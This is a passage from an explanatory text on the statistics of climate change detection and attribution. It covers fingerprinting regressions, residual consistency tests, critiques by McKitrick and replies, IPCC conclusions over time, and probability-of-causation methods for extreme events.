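For the 20-year and 30-year trends ending in 1994, the estimated probability that natural variability alone would produce such a strong match was below 2.5 percent with most of the noise estimates. It was below 5 percent with one control run, where a single extreme event of doubtful realism dominated the result. Hegerl and colleagues also described these figures as the probability that the warming was natural, making the same mistake as the press reports of the five-sigma satellite result.

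They concluded that something outside the climate system had caused a statistically significant warming, but warned that their noise estimate had large uncertainties. They did not attribute the warming to greenhouse gases alone. To do that, they wrote, researchers would need to know more about how the climate responds to the sun, volcanoes and sulphate haze.

The optimal weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by only 10 to 30 percent in most cases. That could lift a ratio from 1.8 to between 2.0 and 2.3, which matters near the threshold but would not make a very weak signal strong. The gain was small partly because the expected pattern was mostly warming nearly everywhere, which a simple global average captures well. Once Hegerl and colleagues removed the global average, the remaining patterns in the model and the observations agreed only modestly, so their evidence came largely from the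 amount of warming and much less from its location.

A follow-up analysis added the cooling effect of sulphate haze to the expected pattern. Hegerl and North report signal-to-noise ratios between 2.8 and 4.9 for recent 30-year trends, depending on the data used to estimate the noise. The optimal weights again raised the ratio by up to 30 percent, but lowered it with some noise data. In winter and spring, the structure of the noise was so uncertain that optimisation was not really feasible. The method was more useful for a much weaker signal, the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle on surface temperature, which North and a colleague could detect only with optimal weights.

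Von Storch, who worked on the 1996 study, later wrote that researchers had "hardly ever" used Hasselmann's optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC, which reported in 2007 that most detection and attribution studies adjusted for noise in this way. But some prominent studies do not, including the 2019 satellite analysis by Santer and colleagues.

By 2001, all the new studies that tested global temperatures for a single human fingerprint had detected it, according to the IPCC's *Optimal Fingerprint Methods*. Results for smaller regions and other variables were less clear, and changes in rainfall were not significant. The follow-up analysis had also found that the 30-year warming trend ending in the 1940s was larger than expected from internal variability, though it stood out less than the recent warming. People had emitted far less carbon dioxide by then, and a test with a single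 pattern could not show how much of that earlier warming they had caused.

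## Assigning the change to causes

Researchers can often detect warming with a single pattern, but they can rarely identify its cause that way. In *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis*, Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues (1997) compared two patterns from the same climate model, one for greenhouse gases alone and one for greenhouse gases and sulphate haze together. The correlation between them was 0.93, because both mainly show warming nearly everywhere. Temperatures that match one pattern will therefore usually match the other. Without the average warming, the correlation fell to 0.32, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from where the warming is stronger or weaker.

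Haze makes the problem harder because its particles, called aerosols, cancel part of the greenhouse warming. A modest rise in temperature could come from weak greenhouse warming with little haze or strong greenhouse warming with a lot of haze.

### Several patterns at once

To separate the causes, researchers give each one its own pattern and scaling factor:

observations = a₁ × greenhouse pattern + a₂ × aerosol pattern + a₃ × natural pattern + noise

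According to the IPCC's 2007 account of the method, attributing a change to people requires at least one human pattern and one natural pattern. The natural pattern is the response to the sun and volcanoes. If researchers split the human pattern into greenhouse gases and aerosols, they no longer have to assume that the model has the relative sizes of the two effects right.

Here is an invented example with two regions and two causes. A model predicts that greenhouse gases warm both the north and the south by 1.0°C. It predicts that aerosols cool the north, where most of the pollution is, by 0.6°C, and the south by 0.1°C. Thermometers show that the north has warmed by 0.5°C and the south by 1.0°C. This gives two equations:

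north: 1.0 × a₁ − 0.6 × a₂ = 0.5

south: 1.0 × a₁ − 0.1 × a₂ = 1.0

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.5 × a₂ = 0.5, so a₂ is 1.0 and a₁ is 1.1. Greenhouse gases warmed each region by 1.1°C, and aerosols cooled the north by 0.6°C and the south by 0.1°C. If the noise in each region is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the 95 percent interval is about 0.9 to 1.3 for a₁ and 0.4 to 1.6 for a₂.

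Averaging the two regions could not have separated the causes. The average rose by 0.75°C, which fits equally well with 1.1°C of greenhouse warming and the predicted aerosol cooling, 0.75°C of greenhouse warming and no aerosol cooling, or 1.45°C of greenhouse warming and twice the predicted cooling.

With more measurements than causes, no set of scaling factors fits exactly, and researchers choose the ones that leave the smallest mismatch, giving noisy measurements less weight. If X is a table with one column for each predicted pattern, the solution is:

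scaling factors = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀC⁻¹y

As before, y is the vector of observations and C is the covariance matrix of the noise. The first bracket accounts for overlap between the patterns, so the regression does not count the same warming twice.

### Reading the intervals

The IPCC reads a cause's scaling factor in two steps. If the factor is significantly greater than 0, researchers have detected a response to that cause. If it is also consistent with 1, the observed response is about as large as the model predicted. The four intervals shown here are invented.

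| 95 percent interval | Detected? | Consistent with the predicted size? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes | The prediction is right to within about 20 percent |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Yes | No | The real response is only 30 to 60 percent of the prediction |
| −0.2 to 1.4 | No | Yes | The data fit no effect, the full predicted effect, or somewhat more |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | Yes | No | The real response is 1.5 to 2.1 times the prediction |

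The data are too noisy for the third interval to show whether the cause has an effect. People often misread it as evidence of no effect, but a longer record might narrow it to 0.8 to 1.2 or to −0.1 to 0.1. The same row shows that a wide interval can easily include the value one.

In the second and fourth rows, the model's response or its forcing may be wrong. A factor well above one can also mean that the regression omits another cause with a similar pattern and attributes the effects of both to the listed cause.

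Researchers convert a scaling factor into degrees by multiplying it by the model's predicted warming. If a model predicts 2°C of greenhouse warming and its factor is 0.3 to 0.6, greenhouse gases caused 0.6 to 1.2°C. A model that predicts the same pattern at half the size would have a factor of 0.6 to 1.2 and give the same answer. Estimates of attributed warming therefore depend much less on the model's sensitivity than forecasts do.

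### When the regression cannot separate causes

In the example, aerosols cooled one region much more than the other. If they instead cooled the north by 0.4°C and the south by 0.3°C, the average cooling would still be 0.35°C, but the pattern would be almost the same as that of greenhouse warming with the sign reversed. The interval for greenhouse gases would be about four times as wide, at plus or minus 1.0, and the interval for aerosols would be plus or minus 2.8. Researchers could learn little from either factor. They would still know the combined effect on average temperature to within 0.14°C, because any extra greenhouse warming in the fit comes with extra aerosol cooling.

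Leaving out a cause creates a different problem, because it can bias the estimates for the remaining causes. With the original numbers, a regression on greenhouse gases alone gives a scaling factor of 0.75, with an interval of 0.6 to 0.9. The researchers would still detect greenhouse warming, but they would think the model overestimated it and would attribute 0.75°C to the gases instead of 1.1°C. The narrow interval doesn't reveal this error, because it accounts for noise but not for missing causes.

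The regression also assumes that the effects of different causes add up. If greenhouse gases alone raised a region's rainfall by 3 percent and aerosols alone lowered it by 2 percent, the two together should raise it by 1 percent. If they instead left it unchanged, the effect of greenhouse gases would depend on the starting point. Adding them to a world with neither would raise rainfall by 3 percent, while removing them from a world with both would lower it by 2 percent. Hannart and Naveau (2018), in *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, consider the assumption well established for large-scale temperature, but point to studies in which it seems to fail for rainfall and in parts of the southern hemisphere.

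### The first studies with several causes

Klaus Hasselmann extended his method from detection to attribution in *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change* (Hasselmann, 1997). He proposed listing the candidate causes, predicting a pattern for each cause or combination of causes, and testing whether the observations agreed with each prediction. Researchers could attribute the change to a candidate only if its prediction agreed with the observations and all the other candidates had been rejected. This rule covers only the listed candidates, so a newly proposed cause could reopen the question.

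Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues applied the approach to surface temperatures. They had one simulation with greenhouse gases, two with greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols, and two with estimated changes in the sun. They wanted a separate pattern for the sun, but the solar pattern looked much like greenhouse warming, and natural variability obscured the differences. So they used two patterns, one for greenhouse warming and one for the part of the aerosol response that was statistically independent of the greenhouse pattern.

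Researchers could use two patterns, one for greenhouse gases and one for aerosols, to plot any temperature trend as a point on a graph. The horizontal position showed how strongly the trend contained the greenhouse pattern, and the vertical position showed the same for the aerosol pattern. They drew an ellipse around the point each simulation predicted, large enough to contain the observed point 90 percent of the time if that simulation's explanation of the trend was right. An observed point outside the ellipse counted against that explanation.

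Annual temperature trends over 30 years were inconclusive because the result changed with technical details of the analysis. The researchers then turned to 50-year trends in northern summers. Aerosols cool most in summer, when there is more sunlight to reflect, and they had increased fairly steadily over the previous 40 to 50 years. The trend from 1946 to 1995 fell well inside the ellipse for greenhouse gases and aerosols together, but far outside the ellipse for greenhouse gases alone, even when the researchers enlarged the latter to 95 percent. The solar simulations ended in 1992, and the observed trend up to that year was just outside their 90 percent ellipse.

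The evidence against greenhouse gases alone as the cause was therefore stronger than the evidence against the sun alone. Testing a second set of data after an inconclusive first test makes a chance finding more likely, although Hegerl and colleagues had physical reasons for choosing summer and reported both results. The simulations also included only the direct effect of aerosols and not their effect on clouds, which the team thought was about as large, so the close match with the combined simulation may have been partly luck.

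The researchers could also suggest causes for the warming in the first half of the twentieth century, which a single pattern had not explained. They thought it was probably an extreme natural swing combined with a small amount of greenhouse warming and possibly a brighter sun.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

In 1990 the IPCC wrote only that humankind was "capable of raising" the global temperature, as Carbon Brief notes in its comparison of the panel's summaries. The panel made a firmer claim in each later assessment. It uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent.

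| Year | Conclusion | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Observed temperature patterns matched simulations better when these included aerosols |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | Longer control runs, and regressions that separated human and natural causes |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | More models, and signs of human influence in the oceans and on every continent except Antarctica |
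| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | A longer record, newer models and better estimates of each cause's contribution |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Further warming, new simulations, and agreement between several attribution methods and an independent calculation |

The 1995 sentence, which set off a public controversy, gave no estimate of how much of the warming people had caused. As Hegerl and colleagues recount, the same report warned that other causes, combined with natural variability, could in principle produce similar patterns. Researchers addressed that objection with regressions that included several causes, and from 2001 the IPCC made claims about what had caused more than half of the warming.

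The IPCC has used the word "unequivocal" for two different claims, which can cause confusion. Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Framing, Context and Methods* (2021), point out that the 2007 report was the first to call the warming itself unequivocal. The IPCC did not apply the word to the human influence until 2021. The 2021 sentence omits the size of that influence, so it is more certain than the 2013 conclusion but less specific. The size appears separately, as a number with a range.

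### How much warming people have caused

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) estimated that people had warmed the world by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Attribution studies, which compared models with observed temperatures, supported this estimate, as did a separate calculation that multiplied the forcing from each human activity by estimates of how strongly the climate responds.

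*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is part of a yearly update of the figure that uses the IPCC's methods. Its best estimate is the average of the central results from three attribution methods, one of which is a regularized version of Hasselmann's fingerprinting. Its range is wide enough to cover the ranges from all three. The table gives warming in °C since 1850–1900, with likely ranges in brackets. The IPCC had published only ranges for the separate causes in 2010–2019, so Forster and colleagues calculated those best estimates afterwards.

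| Cause | 2010–2019, IPCC | 2016–2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human influence | 1.07 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.37 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.40 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.52 (1.1 to 2.0) | 1.63 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Other human causes, mainly aerosols | −0.32 (−0.8 to 0.0) | −0.28 (−0.8 to 0.1) | −0.26 (−0.8 to 0.2) |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.03 (−0.1 to 0.1) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) |
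| Observed warming | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.39 |

People have therefore caused essentially all of the observed warming, and greenhouse gases alone would have caused more warming than has occurred. The estimates also show the same trade-off as the two-region example. For 2016–2025, the uncertainty is about ±0.45°C for greenhouse gases and about the same for other human causes. The uncertainty for their sum is only ±0.25°C, whereas independent errors would make it about ±0.64°C. It is smaller because the observations constrain the total much better than the split. For example, greenhouse warming of 2.0°C with aerosol cooling of 0.8°C gives nearly the same total as greenhouse warming of 1.3°C with aerosol cooling of 0.1°C.

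The split matters for the future because aerosols fall out of the air within days or weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. When countries clean up their air, they remove aerosols that had been offsetting some of the warming. According to Forster and colleagues, falling aerosol emissions are the main reason human-caused warming has sped up since the 2000s, although carbon dioxide still contributes most to the total rate. That rate was 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025 (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). If it continues, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

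Some of the change between reports comes from better data and methods. In 2018 the IPCC put human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0°C. When Forster and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same year, they got 1.12°C.

### The world without human influence

A scaling factor measures how well a pattern fits, but a good fit does not by itself prove a cause. Hannart and Naveau criticise the common practice of treating the probability that a scaling factor is above zero as the probability that the cause produced the change. They propose using definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who builds on the old idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

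They explain the definitions with a light bulb. If the bulb lights only when two switches are both on, turning on each switch is a necessary but not sufficient cause of the light. If either switch can light it alone, turning on each is sufficient but not necessary. If there is only one switch, turning it on is both necessary and sufficient.

For the climate, the bulb and switches become probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability of an event in the world with human influence, and p₀ its probability in the same world without it. Then:

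probability that human influence was necessary = 1 − p₀/p₁

probability that it was sufficient = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

probability that it was both = p₁ − p₀

These formulas hold if nothing else affects both human influence and the event, and if human influence never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. Where the formulas give a negative number, the probability is zero.

The answer depends on what counts as the event. The probabilities p₁ and p₀ in this table are invented, but they follow an argument by Hannart and Naveau about global warming.

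| Event | p₁ | p₀ | Necessary | Sufficient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warming at all | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Warming above an intermediate threshold | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Warming at least as large as observed | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Natural variability can easily produce a little warming, so the first event does not require human influence. The third almost certainly does, but human influence produces that much warming only half the time. The intermediate threshold best separates the world with human influence from the world without it. Hannart and Naveau recommend choosing the threshold that best separates the two, as long as the real climate has passed it.

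Pearl's definitions require an experiment in which someone switches the cause on or off and changes nothing else. Climate scientists run this experiment in a model. They simulate the past century many times with all the forcings and many times with only the sun and volcanoes, then count how often the event occurs in each set. If the question is about carbon dioxide, the second set should include every forcing except carbon dioxide. Modelling centres had usually run simulations with carbon dioxide alone, which give the same answer only if the effects of the forcings add together. Hannart and Naveau asked them to run simulations that leave out only carbon dioxide.

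They tested their approach on twentieth-century temperatures in six regions over nine decades and found a probability of 0.9999 that human influence was a necessary and sufficient cause of the observed change. When they used only the global average, the probability was 0.978, so most of the extra certainty came from the pattern of warming across regions and decades. For changes in global rainfall since 1979, the approach gave a probability of only 0.43, although the study that supplied the data had called a human cause likely.

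Hannart and Naveau compare their 0.9999 with the IPCC's 95 percent from 2013 and suggest that the IPCC's experts may have been too cautious, but the two figures are for different claims. The IPCC's was for the claim that people had caused more than half of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, which is harder to establish than that they had caused a change large enough to pass a chosen threshold. The 0.9999 also came from the simulations of a single model. Multiplying all the uncertainties by 2.4 would lower it to 0.95.

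### Single weather events

Researchers can use the same two probabilities for a heatwave or flood. They usually report either the ratio p₁/p₀, which is how many times more likely human influence has made the event, or 1 − p₀/p₁, the probability that human influence was necessary. Human influence is rarely a sufficient cause, because extreme weather is unusual even in a warmer world. For a heatwave in Argentina in December 2013, Hannart and Naveau found that the probability that human influence was both necessary and sufficient was at most 0.35, whatever threshold they chose.

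In 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published the best-known early case, a study of the European summer of 2003. They set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 summer average, which no other summer since 1851 had passed, and estimated how often summers would pass it with and without human influence. They concluded with more than 90 percent confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. A doubled risk means a probability of 0.5 that human influence was necessary. They did not claim that summers like 2003 would have been impossible without it.

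Some climate scientists think it is often wrong to ask how much warming changed the probability of an extreme event. In 2015 Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued that models simulate the effect of warming on heat and moisture much better than its effect on winds and storm tracks. A study that tries to estimate the probability of the whole event may therefore find no effect, and readers may take this to mean that climate change played no part. They preferred to take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse warming had made its effects. Climate scientists call this a storyline approach.

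A storyline study might find that a storm dropped 100 millimetres of rain and would have dropped 90 in a cooler world. Defenders of the probability approach reply that this result leaves out whether such storms have become more or less common. If warming had made them half as frequent, floods like this one might have become rarer even though each storm now drops more rain. The storyline result would still be correct, but a city deciding how high to build its flood defences would also need to know how often the storms come.

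## Checking the result, and disputes over the method

A regression will produce scaling factors from any set of patterns, even if the climate model simulates natural variability badly or the researchers have left out an important cause. To look for such problems, researchers subtract the fitted patterns from the observations and examine what remains, called the residuals. If the patterns account for everything except internal variability, the residuals should look like the noise the researchers assumed at the start.

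Allen and Tett turned this idea into a formal check, the residual consistency test. With a for the list of scaling factors and the other symbols as before, researchers calculate:

r² = (y − Xa)ᵀC⁻¹(y − Xa)

If the noise in each measurement is independent, r² is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its noise variance. Each measurement should contribute about 1, but fitting the patterns absorbs some of the noise, so r² should be close to the number of measurements minus the number of patterns. A much larger value means the residuals are too big for the assumed noise to explain.

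In the earlier two-region example with independent noise, the model predicted warming of 2°C and 1°C, the observed changes were −1°C and 1.5°C, and the best scaling factor was 1.1. The residuals are −1 − 2.2 = −3.2°C and 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4°C. Dividing their squares by the noise variances of 4 and 0.25 gives 2.56 + 0.64, so r² is 3.2. With two measurements and one pattern, noise alone would produce a value at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result just passes at the usual 5 percent threshold.

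If the model had simulated a noise variance of only 2 in the first region, refitting the pattern would give an r² of 5.3. Noise alone would produce a value that large only 2 percent of the time. The result would fail the check, so the researchers should not trust the confidence interval.

### What passing and failing mean

If a result fails the test, something is wrong, but the test does not identify the cause. The model may simulate too little variability, the observations may contain errors that the researchers ignored, or the predicted patterns may have the wrong shape. Passing means only that the researchers have found no reason to distrust their uncertainty estimates. Allen and Tett stress that it does not prove the estimates right, because the test may be too weak to reveal a serious fault.

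They used the test mainly to decide how many patterns of natural variability to keep in the noise estimate. They compared weather-balloon temperatures at different latitudes and heights in 1986–1995 with those in 1961–1980. With 12 patterns kept, the residuals were consistent with the model's noise. They detected the response to greenhouse gases, but could not distinguish the combined response to sulphate haze and ozone loss from zero.

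With 16 noise patterns, the confidence intervals became much narrower and the analysis seemed to detect haze and ozone loss as well. But the residuals failed the test with more than 12 or 13 patterns, because the model had too little variability in the extra patterns. Allen and Tett called the results with 16 patterns meaningless. Without the test, a researcher could easily have reported them as a discovery.

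The test cannot detect noise that has the same pattern as the signal. Suppose natural variability warms the first region by an extra 2°C and the second by an extra 1°C, matching the predicted pattern. The scaling factor rises from 1.1 to 2.1, but r² stays at 3.2 because the regression attributes all the extra warming to the signal. No statistical test on a single set of observations can reveal this error. Comparing successive periods might help if the human signal grows smoothly and the natural swings do not.

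Errors can also cancel, so a model with too much variability over large areas and too little over small ones may produce a reasonable total. When Allen and Tett kept only four to six noise patterns, the test was too weak to detect a factor-of-two error in a model's variance.

In *Assessing the robustness of zonal mean climate change detection*, Thorne, Jones and colleagues (2002) reported several cases in which they detected no signal or the results failed a consistency test.

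### McKitrick's critique and the reply

In 2021 the Canadian economist Ross McKitrick published a critique of Allen and Tett's method in *Climate Dynamics*, which had also published their paper. He argued that nobody had proved the method reliable, which does not mean that its results are wrong.

One objection is that the method may be biased. An unbiased method gives the right answer on average, although noise will push any single estimate too high or too low. Allen and Tett relied on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which identifies the conditions under which a regression gives the most precise unbiased estimate. McKitrick pointed out that they had not stated the condition that the noise must be unrelated to the predicted patterns. If the regression omits a cause whose pattern resembles one of the listed patterns, this condition fails and the scaling factors are biased. He listed six statements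 that would have to be proved before anyone could rely on the method.

He also objected that Allen and Tett had never written down the test's null hypothesis, the exact statement that a test is meant to reject. They had said only that the simulated variability should be "adequate". He showed that if the assumed noise is slightly larger than the residuals everywhere, a result will always pass the test, even if the regression omits an important cause.

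The earlier example with greenhouse gases and aerosols shows how this can happen. The true scaling factor for greenhouse gases was 1.1, but a regression that left out aerosols gave 0.75, with residuals of −0.25°C in the north and 0.25°C in the south. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1°C, r² is 12.5 and the result clearly fails the check. If a model overestimates the noise as 0.2°C, r² falls to 3.1 and the result passes. The estimate is still 0.75, with a 95 percent interval of 0.47 to 1.03 that excludes the true value of 1.1.

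McKitrick's third objection is that the method is circular. To test whether greenhouse gases affect the climate, researchers need to know how it would vary if the gases had no effect. But they estimate that variation using climate models, which are already built on the assumption that the gases have a large effect.

Chen, Chen and Mu (2022) replied that the method withstands much of this criticism, provided that the control runs are statistically independent of the observations and the variability in those runs matches real variability.

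The first condition is fairly easy to defend, because the random weather in a simulation has no connection to the weather that thermometers recorded. If it holds, taking the weights from a model does not bias the scaling factors. The second is harder to defend. If it fails, Chen and colleagues say, the scaling factors are still right on average but are no longer as precise as possible. The problem can be more serious than that, because a wrong estimate of the noise also gives wrong confidence intervals, and intervals that are too narrow lead to false detections.

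Chen and colleagues also supplied the missing null hypothesis, that the simulated and real noise have the same covariance matrix. They showed that r² then follows the distribution Allen and Tett had used. They left open how often the test would detect a mismatch, and suggested comparing it with another standard test.

The reply by Chen and colleagues does not solve the problem of omitted causes. Independent control runs ensure that the weights add no bias, but they still have to assume that the real noise is unrelated to the predicted patterns. Researchers need physical knowledge to judge whether they have left out a cause. McKitrick is also right that no single test can check every assumption in a regression.

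The charge of circularity is weaker. Control runs hold greenhouse gases constant, so the noise estimate contains no warming from rising emissions. The same simulated physics affects both natural swings and the response to greenhouse gases. But a model that amplifies every disturbance tends to have larger slow swings, which make detection harder. The objection is therefore useful only where it concerns whether simulated variability is realistic, which is Chen and colleagues' second condition.

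### A second argument, over total least squares

The direct exchange between McKitrick and the method's creators was short. According to McKitrick (2022), Myles Allen replied that later work had superseded the 1999 framework. In *Climate attribution method overstates “fingerprints” of external forcing*, McKitrick (2023) wrote that Allen and Tett had still not submitted a reply to the journal. He also complained that *Climate Dynamics* had published Chen and colleagues' paper after rejecting an earlier submission that he had refereed, and said the journal was investigating.

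In *Total least squares bias in climate fingerprinting regressions with heterogeneous noise variances*, McKitrick (2024) tested total least squares, the later method that allows for noise in the predicted patterns. He created artificial data with a known scaling factor and checked whether the method recovered it. Human and natural patterns from climate models tend to have opposite trends, with an average correlation of −0.6 in his sample. With patterns like these, total least squares usually gave a scaling factor that was too high, and it could indicate a human influence when the true effect was zero. He concluded that the method is poorly suited to testing whether the effect is zero.

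Two climate journals had rejected this work. Their referees objected that researchers know how much noise the predicted pattern contains, because averaging n simulations reduces the variance of the noise to 1/n of that in a single simulation. McKitrick answered that 1/n is the right ratio between the noise variance in the pattern and that in the real climate only if each simulation is as noisy as the real climate.

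He was right to question that assumption. Li and Li found in August 2026 that models overstate variability in most regions. In a second study that September, they corrected the ratio and still detected a human influence in every region they tested. Their best estimates were generally similar with and without the correction.

Some detections did not rely on total least squares. Allen and Tett's 1999 analysis used a regression that tends to underestimate scaling factors when the patterns are noisy, and McKitrick accepts that kind of regression for testing whether an effect is zero. *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed another alternative to total least squares and again found a human effect on global warming.

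### Why confidence intervals were too narrow

If researchers could repeat a study many times, 90 percent of its 90 percent confidence intervals should contain the true value. Researchers can't repeat the twentieth century, but they can treat a simulation as if it were the observations, apply their method to it, and check whether the interval contains the known true value.

Many fingerprinting methods fail this check. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (Baugh and McKinnon, 2022) explains that researchers usually estimated the noise from a limited number of simulations and then treated the estimate as exact. Errors in the estimate matter most for the patterns that seem to vary least, because the regression gives those patterns the most weight.

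Studies in 2019 and 2021 tried to correct the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many randomly resampled versions of the data to see how much the answer changes. Baugh and McKinnon instead included uncertainty about the noise in the calculation itself. They described natural variability with mathematical patterns chosen in advance, so they did not have to estimate the patterns' shapes from a few simulations. In tests on climate models, the share of their intervals that contained the true value was closer to the intended percentage. Their method also detected human-caused warming in observed temperatures with more confidence than the standard method did.

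In 2025 Li and Li derived a new formula for the uncertainty in the scaling factors. In simulated studies, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time in nearly all settings, while intervals from two earlier corrections still contained it less often than they should have.

Li and Li's September 2026 method relies on the fact that a few large patterns, such as El Niño, account for much of natural variability. When simulations are scarce, researchers overestimate the strength of these patterns and slightly underestimate the background noise. The method corrects both errors, then chooses how much weight to give each pattern. In one simulated study with 520 measurements and 100 control samples, 90 percent intervals contained the true value 80.6 percent of the time without the corrections and 88.9 percent of the time with them.

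### Where the new method changes the answer

Li and Li applied the September method to surface temperatures from 1951 to 2020 in eight regions, from the whole globe to parts of North America. They averaged the observations over five-year periods and compared them with simulations of greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural forcings. They combined greenhouse gases and aerosols into a single human pattern.

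The table compares their results with those from an older shrinkage method, with both adjusted for differences between simulated and observed variability. "As predicted" means that the 90 percent interval for the human scaling factor includes 1.

| Region | Human influence, older method | Human influence, new method | Residuals consistent with noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globe | Detected, larger than predicted | Detected, larger than predicted | No |
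| Northern hemisphere | Detected, larger than predicted | Detected, larger than predicted | No |
| North America | Detected, as predicted | Detected, smaller than predicted | Yes |
| Western North America | Detected, as predicted | Detected, smaller than predicted | Yes |
| Central North America | Detected, as predicted | Detected, smaller than predicted | Yes |

In North America, the choice of method therefore affects whether the models seem to predict the right amount of human-caused warming, but not whether researchers detect it. Globally, both methods suggest that the models underestimate human-caused warming.

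Conclusions about the sun and volcanoes are much less stable. Researchers who use the older method and assume that simulated and observed variability are equal detect a natural influence of about the predicted size only in North America. With the new method and the adjustment for variability, Li and Li also detected one for the globe and the northern hemisphere. In Eurasia, the new method gave a natural scaling factor significantly below zero. Taken literally, this means that volcanic eruptions warm Eurasia where the models predict cooling. Li and Li think the result may reflect the difficulty of estimating a weak signal over such a large and varied area.

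The failed residual test is a more serious problem for the global result. One correction factor may not fit such a large area, as in Li and Li's August study. That study also found that this kind of test rejects correct models about 15 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent, when researchers have to estimate the correction factor. But this higher rate is unlikely to explain the September failures, where the probability of such large residuals was close to zero. The finding that models underestimate global warming since 1951 is therefore less secure than its narrow interval suggests. The detection of a human influence is more robust, since it did not depend on the choice of method or on whether the correction was applied.

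### The 1995 chapter

The first major public dispute over these statistical arguments followed the IPCC's 1995 finding of a discernible human influence on climate. Benjamin Santer, who later led the satellite studies, was the lead author of the chapter that supported the finding. Governments agreed on the wording of the summary at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, and Santer revised the chapter afterwards.

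In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. He said that the chapter's authors had removed expressions of doubt after reviewers had accepted the text. One deleted sentence said that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, made similar accusations.

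Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that IPCC rules required them to respond to comments from reviewers and governments, including those made in Madrid, and that the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders supported them, but Santer (2010) was still answering claims of dubious professional conduct 14 years later. He complained that a journalist had repeated the claims without a balanced account of the rebuttals.

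Seitz's accusation was about procedure, not the quality of the evidence. Li and Li's reanalysis of the same period supports the chapter's cautious conclusion.

### The 2025 Energy Department report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five authors whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. They included McKitrick, as well as John Christy and Roy Spencer, who produce the University of Alabama in Huntsville's satellite temperature record. In the chapter on attribution, the five argued that the IPCC was too confident about the causes of warming. They cited doubts about how well models simulate natural variability, uncertainty about past changes in the sun, and McKitrick's criticisms of fingerprinting.

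More than 85 scientists published a detailed reply in September 2025. They said that the report presented evidence selectively and misrepresented it, and that the case for human-caused warming did not depend on a single statistical method.

One disagreement was about the difference between detection and emergence. A signal has emerged at a place when it is large compared with the natural variability there. The IPCC's 2021 assessment included a table of which changes had emerged in different regions, and critics objected to using it as if it were a list of detected changes. Researchers can often detect a signal before it has emerged at any single place, because they can combine data from many places and years.

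The confusion can also lead people to overstate a change. Detecting an increase in heavy rainfall across a continent does not show that the increase has emerged in any particular town, where engineers may still be unable to see it in their rain gauge records.

Wright dissolved the group in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. In February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, relying mainly on legal arguments. None of these decisions settled the statistical questions. Research published in 2026 supports some of the criticism of how researchers calculate uncertainty, but still finds a human influence on temperature.

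### How much depends on the statistics

Allen and Tett thought that statistics alone could not establish the cause of warming. They wrote that attribution is logically impossible unless researchers use physical arguments to limit the number of rival explanations. They also warned against relying only on temperature data.

Basic physics gives a rough estimate of human-caused warming without any fingerprinting. By 2011 the total human forcing was 2.29 watts per square metre, or about 62 percent of the 3.7 watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a doubling eventually causes 3°C of warming, that forcing should eventually cause about 1.9°C, or between 0.9 and 2.8°C using the Charney report's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C per doubling. The observed warming by 2010–2019 was 1.06°C, and the oceans had not finished warming in response to the forcing. This calculation shows that human activities are a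 large enough cause to explain the observed warming, but its range is too wide to show whether they caused 80 percent of it or 120 percent.

The cooling of the upper stratosphere also helps to rule out the sun as the cause of the warming, and the isotope and oxygen measurements link the extra carbon dioxide to fossil fuels. None of this evidence depends on total least squares or the residual consistency test, although some of it relies on climate models to estimate natural variability.

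The statistics matter most for the exact amounts. If all the likely ranges in the yearly update by Forster and colleagues were twice as wide, the estimate of human-caused warming for 2016–2025 would be about 0.7 to 1.7°C. Even the lower end is more than half of the observed 1.26°C, so the claim that people caused most of the warming would still hold. But the range for greenhouse gases alone would be about 0.6 to 2.4°C, and researchers could say much less about how much warming aerosols have offset.

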